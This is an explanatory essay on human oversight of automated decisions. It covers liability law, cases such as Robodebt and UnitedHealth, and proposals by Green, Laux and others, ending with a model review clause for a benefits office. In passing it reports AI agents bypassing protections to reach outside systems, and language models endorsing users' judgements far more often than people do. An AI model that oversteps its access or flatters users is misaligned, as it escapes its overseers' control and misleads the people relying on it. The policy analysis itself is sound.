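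The directive might have done little for people whose cases had a human reviewer. According to its preamble, it did not need to cover harm caused by a person's decision if the AI system had only given that person information or advice, since victims could trace the harm to a human act as easily as in any other case. The experiments on radiologists suggest that this is too optimistic, because wrong advice can cause an error the reviewer would not have made alone.

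The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective. The manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when someone else's mistake contributed to the harm, so a software company couldn't avoid liability by arguing that an officer should have noticed the error.

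However, the directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not purely financial losses. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program could use it, but the claimant who lost her payments over a £900 deposit could not use it to recover the money. She might have a claim if the refusal caused a medically recognised psychological injury, though proving the cause would be difficult.

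People can claim compensation under the GDPR for financial losses and distress if an organisation broke data-protection law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that an organisation can't avoid paying simply by blaming an employee who ignored its instructions. This makes it harder to use a reviewer as a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. But a sincere review that reaches the wrong answer might not break the GDPR.

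*Data protection and privacy risks*, a January 2026 report from the ICO, anticipates that organisations may try to blame AI agents. It rejects the idea that agents are legal entities and states that using them does not remove an organisation's responsibility for how it handles personal data. The UK regulator repeated the point in October, after reports that agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that the ICO's director of technology regulation said agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO has made enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute but has not announced any findings. Its statement does not settle how responsibility is divided between an agent's developer and a business that uses it.

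### Are organisations liable enough already?

A lawyer could reasonably object that none of this requires a separate category for human judgement. An organisation is already responsible for its decisions, whether an employee, a program or both made them. If it has to pay for every wrongful refusal, it has a reason to find the cheapest remedy, which might be better software, more training or fewer files per officer. A court doesn't need to know which remedy is best. Defining the reviewer's task more precisely could even backfire by making it easier for managers to blame the reviewer.

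A small Canadian case from 2024 supports this view. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$800, without having to decide which employee should have caught the error.

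The argument also works well for fines when there is no human review. The Dutch data-protection authority could fine Uber €825 million over its driver deactivations without naming a reviewer, because it found there wasn't one. Fines put less pressure on public bodies. When the same regulator fined the Dutch tax authority €2.75 million and later €3.7 million over its handling of personal data, the money in effect moved from one part of the state to another.

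Liability is much harder to establish when an organisation insists that a person took part in the decision. The Air Canada passenger had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but UnitedHealth's patients have no comparable record of a doctor's review. More than two years after they sued, they still needed a court order to get records of how the company oversaw its program.

Even a claimant with good evidence needs to point to a rule that the review broke. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that the GDPR makes organisations accountable for providing meaningful human review but sets no quality requirements for the reviewers' decisions. The people affected therefore have to accept whatever review they get. Nobody is held responsible for the quality of a review, although managers are responsible for whether it took place.

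Liability doesn't guarantee that an organisation learns from its mistakes. In March 2017 a member of the Australian tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled that income averaging could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor stopped the practice. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't rely on them. The same month, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority wrote a memo warning that the authority had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo, which became public only in 2020.

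These officials didn't lack information, so a better record of individual reviews might not have changed their minds. But an organisation that wants to improve needs to know what went wrong. Suppose the benefits office pays £100,000 to settle claims from people it wrongly refused. The managers can't tell the cause from the size of the bill, so they might send the officers on a course when the real problem was a threshold that flagged too many people or a screen that hid the bank entries.

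Payments to large groups may also do little for any one person. Robodebt's first settlement of A$112 million covered about 400,000 people, an average of A$280 each before legal costs, on top of refunds. In the UnitedHealth case, *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) proposes measuring the loss as the extra premium members paid for a review they didn't receive. If that came to $5 a month, a member would be owed $60 for a year. The total could be large for the insurer, but $60 is far less than the cost of a year's care for a family like Lokken's. As an alternative, the plaintiffs propose compensation for the broken contract terms.

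An appeal can restore a patient's care much sooner, but few patients file one. The UnitedHealth complaint alleges that only 0.2% of patients appealed and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 patients may have had weaker cases, so the 90% rate can't be applied to them. But if even a tenth of their denials were wrong, 998 people would have gone without care they were entitled to or paid for it themselves, and the insurer would not have learned of these errors through appeals.

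## Proposals to define and govern the judgement

Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent failures of human review. They disagree about whether to start with proof that review works, the reviewer's incentives, a written procedure or the people around the reviewer.

### Proof before adoption

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasised officials' discretion to depart from an output, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared what these documents expect of reviewers with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people can't reliably meet any of these expectations. The studies of radiologists and judges mostly support this conclusion, although Green acknowledges that Allegheny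 County's call workers caught many wrong scores.

Crootof and colleagues call the habit of adding a person to fix an algorithm's failings the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Green worries that the added person makes an unsuitable system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, so it has to be good enough to justify those changes, and a judge's discretion doesn't make it good enough.

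Green would therefore require a government agency to justify a system in writing before using it. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests show the algorithm can be trusted, given what is at stake.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
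| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

The benefits office's system would hardly count as trustworthy, because 30% of its flags are wrong. The office would have to avoid using it for discretionary hardship payments. For ordinary claims, where fixed rules determine who is entitled, the office could use the flags only if research showed that they helped.

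The table is also a response to the objection that more human judgement may mean more error where a model outperforms people. The benefits office's officers, for example, would add more mistakes than they removed if they reviewed a system whose flags were nearly always right. Green would let such a system make most routine decisions, and warns that too much human involvement could make them worse. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), which reviews research on running AI systems, recommends a compromise called *selective human oversight*, in which people concentrate on high-risk, ambiguous or unexpected cases. Researchers have not settled what should trigger a review, who should carry it out and what happens when reviewers disagree.

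The table's result depends on who fills it in. Green treats bail as a decision that needs discretion because judges have to balance several considerations, so people would keep making it. But in the city where researchers compared 62 judges with an algorithm, the law let judges consider only the risk of misconduct. Under that law, the algorithm, which did better than most of the judges, might take over.

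If people will use the algorithm to make decisions, the agency must also show that it improves those decisions. Green suggests cheap experiments with members of the public, followed by tests with the agency's own staff and monitoring after adoption. The office could give its officers 200 old claims with known answers and show them the flag on half. If the officers decided 85 of 100 correctly without the flag and only 80 with it, the office should not show them the flag, even if the system is accurate by itself. None of the policies Green surveyed required such a test before adoption.

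Such tests are worthwhile because remedies that look sensible can fail. Green considers one remedy promising, which is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the output. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, describes a later experiment in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI that became steadily less reliable. By the end, when the AI was always wrong, physicians who had formed a view first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

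Finally, the agency would publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments similarly need the City Council's approval to use surveillance technology. This stage is the best available answer to the objection that rules on human judgement legitimise systems nobody should use, because it lets outsiders reject the system itself, which better review can't do. Green points out that even perfect reviewers would make an unjust system harder to oppose.

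### Designing for reviewers who fail

Johann Laux, a legal scholar, supports much of Green's proposal but doubts that evidence can always settle the matter. An agency can count injuries, but it can't measure fairness until someone has decided what a fair result would be. Laux's own proposal is *institutionalised distrust*, which Crick describes as shifting attention from the individual reviewer to the institution around her. It borrows from democratic theory. Citizens can trust a government partly because elections, courts and the separation of powers guard against incompetent or corrupt rulers. Laux would guard against incompetent or badly motivated overseers in the same spirit, with six principles:

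- Justification: the institution shows that its overseers are competent, preferably by testing them.
- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they don't come to depend on one client.
- Collective decisions: several people decide together.
- Limited competence of institutions: no single oversight body holds all the power.
- Justiciability and accountability: people can complain, appeal or sue.
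- Transparency: the institution publishes how its overseers work and how well they perform.

For the benefits office, these principles mostly affect who does the testing. Under institutionalised distrust, the manager who sets the officers' targets would not also choose which of their files to check.

The principles can conflict, since frequent rotation gives an auditor less time to learn how a system works. Their effect on competence is also less certain than their effect on incentives. Laux thinks two reviewers are usually too few to improve accuracy by pooling their judgements, and that a third would help. If three officers each decide 80% of claims correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 35% of the time. Using three reviewers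 would also increase the work from 500 hours to 1,500, so the office would probably reserve them for its hardest claims.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) discuss what to call the people who oversee automated decisions. They compare a person to a *gate* if the process can't produce a decision without her, and to a *switch* if the process runs by itself but she can intervene. An officer whose confirmation is required to stop a payment is a gate. A manager who studies last month's errors and adjusts the system is a switch, although he can affect only later decisions.

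Someone who sets limits in advance also counts as a switch, provided that people can revisit those limits while the system is in use. The term therefore covers the choice of threshold, which the AI Act's oversight articles leave out. Baum and Laux would call the choice design rather than oversight if the software company fixed the threshold and nobody could change it.

However, an officer who confirms every flag in ten seconds counts as a gate just as much as one who reviews each flag carefully. Baum and Laux therefore treat the ability to intervene effectively as a separate requirement. They also warn about having the same person help to produce decisions and oversee the process behind them, because that person may be poorly placed to correct it. Courts may face this problem under the AI Act. *Judges-in-the-loop* examines what would follow if courts made the judges who use a system responsible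 for overseeing it.

### Putting the procedure in writing

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a repeated process in which a person monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do and intervenes if necessary. In the case of the £900 deposit, the officer notices that the money came from the claimant's sister, sees that a refusal could leave the claimant without rent money, decides that the flag is wrong and clears it.

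The process has at least three levels. The officer works at the *real-time* level, where she can correct one output before it does harm. At the *systemic* level, an engineer might notice that repaid loans caused 40 flags and change the software. At the *compliance* level, someone might check whether those flags fall mainly on one nationality and, if so, require a remedy. With a written procedure for all three, the officer would know where to send a problem she can't solve.

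This framework does more than the others to name, assign and record the judgement. Gaube and colleagues set a demanding standard by defining effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe, but their template doesn't include a way to measure whether oversight meets it. In their hiring example, overseers intervene according to their training and "their own discretion". They completed the template for four domains and found that it revealed hidden risks, but they didn't measure whether overseers who used it caught more errors.

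An office could fill in every box of a template like this while the officer who takes ten seconds carried on as before, even if a signature were required. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) proposes rules for safety-critical engineering that treat human judgement as a separate type of work. For some of that work, nobody may release what an AI has produced until an authorised person has accepted it on the record. If no authorised process exists yet, the work counts as "not ready". These rules prevent a team from skipping the judgement, but they guarantee only that the right person accepted the work, because "human authority does not imply human correctness".

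*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists some better remedies, including having reviewers give reasons when they agree with a system as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of the agreements. The officer who spends ten seconds on each file could paste the same reason into every one, but she couldn't control what a colleague found on reopening them. Green's tests and Laux's independent checks therefore address the objection about paper compliance better than Gaube and colleagues' template does.

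### The people around the reviewer

The proposals so far mostly treat skill as something an individual reviewer has or lacks. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that skill comes largely from working with other people. Good oversight would then depend on the reviewer's relationships with her colleagues, the system's developers and the people her decisions affect.

An officer who is unsure about a deposit might ask a colleague who has seen many family loans. If the software gives her a precise fraud score, she may not ask. Banks worries that AI will discourage such conversations, and that professionals who get used to agreeable software will tolerate less criticism from each other. She cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgements 49% more often than people did.

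Banks's theory helps explain why two offices with the same software and written procedure might perform differently. It helps less with the four questions. The office could assign an experienced colleague to each officer and hold regular meetings with the software company, but a record of a meeting would not show that anyone learned from it. The theory also does not answer the objection about models that outperform people, since two officers might persuade each other to clear a correct flag.

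Crick proposes three tests for whether human involvement is real: controllability, authority and contestability. If an arrangement fails any of them, the presence of a person may hide that the organisation has in effect delegated the decision to software. A committee of the UK Parliament had reported in September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. Crick adds that a reviewer needs permission to act on her own view, as well as the practical power to do so in the time available. Where managers prohibited overrides, Poland's client advisors lacked that permission, whatever their formal powers.

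Contestability requires that claimants know enough about the AI's role to challenge it and have an effective way to do so. Laux's principles also provide for appeals, but Crick makes claimants' ability to challenge the AI's role part of the test of whether human involvement is real.

Assigning a decision to a named officer can make that officer easier to blame. After a wrong facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and the technology companies blamed the people using the system. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so investigators would have had to reject 96 of every 100 matches.

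Green's proposal focuses on the earlier question of whether the police should have adopted the system. He wouldn't excuse reviewers entirely, but would hold them less responsible if their leaders chose an unsuitable system or gave them a task that people can't reasonably perform. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses a similar condition, called *tracing*, which requires that responsibility lead to someone who understood the system and could influence it. Merely naming a manager doesn't satisfy this condition. Chiodo and colleagues likewise want the law to distinguish between kinds of review without making scapegoats of reviewers.

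Other proposals could make the problem worse. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that overseers can become scapegoats, but a completed template gives an organisation the names of people to blame. Laux raises the possibility of making overseers personally liable where current law does not. This could discourage carelessness, but it might also lead a frightened officer to confirm every flag if she thought a refusal that matched the software's advice would be easier to defend.

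### A clause for the benefits office

The office could combine the most useful parts of these proposals in a clause like the one below. Its wording on what an officer may do follows *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), which recommends that audits state when a person must review a result and whether she may correct it, reject it or stop the system.

| Part | Text | Main sources |
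|---|---|---|
| Name | A *flag decision* is an officer's choice to confirm a flag, override it because it is wrong, make an exception although it is right, or escalate the claim. | *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*; *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* |
| Assignment | The officer who opens the claim makes the flag decision. She needs no permission to override a flag and has at least 30 minutes for each file. The head of review sets the threshold and reconsiders it every year. | Gaube and colleagues; Crick; Baum and Laux |
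| Record | Before the decision takes effect, the officer records her choice and the evidence for it, even if she agrees with the flag. | Gaube and colleagues; *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* |
| Test | Before adopting the system, the office tests whether officers decide better with the flags than without them. Each year, reviewers from outside the team redecide 20 confirmed and 10 cleared flags per officer, without seeing the flags or the first decisions. | Green; Laux |
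| Response | If the flags make decisions worse, or if review adds more mistakes than it removes, the head of review changes the procedure or suspends the system, and publishes the reasons. | Green; Laux |
| Responsibility | The office answers for wrong decisions. It disciplines an officer only if she had the time, information and authority to decide properly. | Green; *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* |
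| Notice | A refusal letter tells the claimant that software flagged her claim, why the officer refused it and how to appeal. | Crick; Laux |

Unlike any of the proposals, the clause separates exceptions from overrides, so that the software company can tell which flags to fix. If officers keep making the same exception, the office could give it a review date, as British banks do with post-model adjustments.

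The yearly test would cover 150 files and take 75 hours, or 15% of officers' review time. The office could replace part of the test with seeded errors. The confirmed flags show how many wrong flags officers miss. The cleared flags show whether review removes more mistakes than it adds, which it does only if more than half of them were wrong. If most of them were right, the office should restrict overrides to the kinds of case that officers judge well, or openly weigh whether preventing a few wrongful refusals justifies the extra improper payments.

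If the test identified the officer who spent ten seconds on each file, her manager would first have to check whether she had 30 minutes for each one. If she did, the office could retrain or discipline her. If a backlog had left her with two minutes, the head of review would be accountable for the workload.

The clause can't provide the public approval Green wants, because an office can't give itself that approval. An office with a harmful system could adopt the whole clause, publish good test results and use them to argue against a ban. To prevent this, an elected body would have to decide whether the office may use the system at all.
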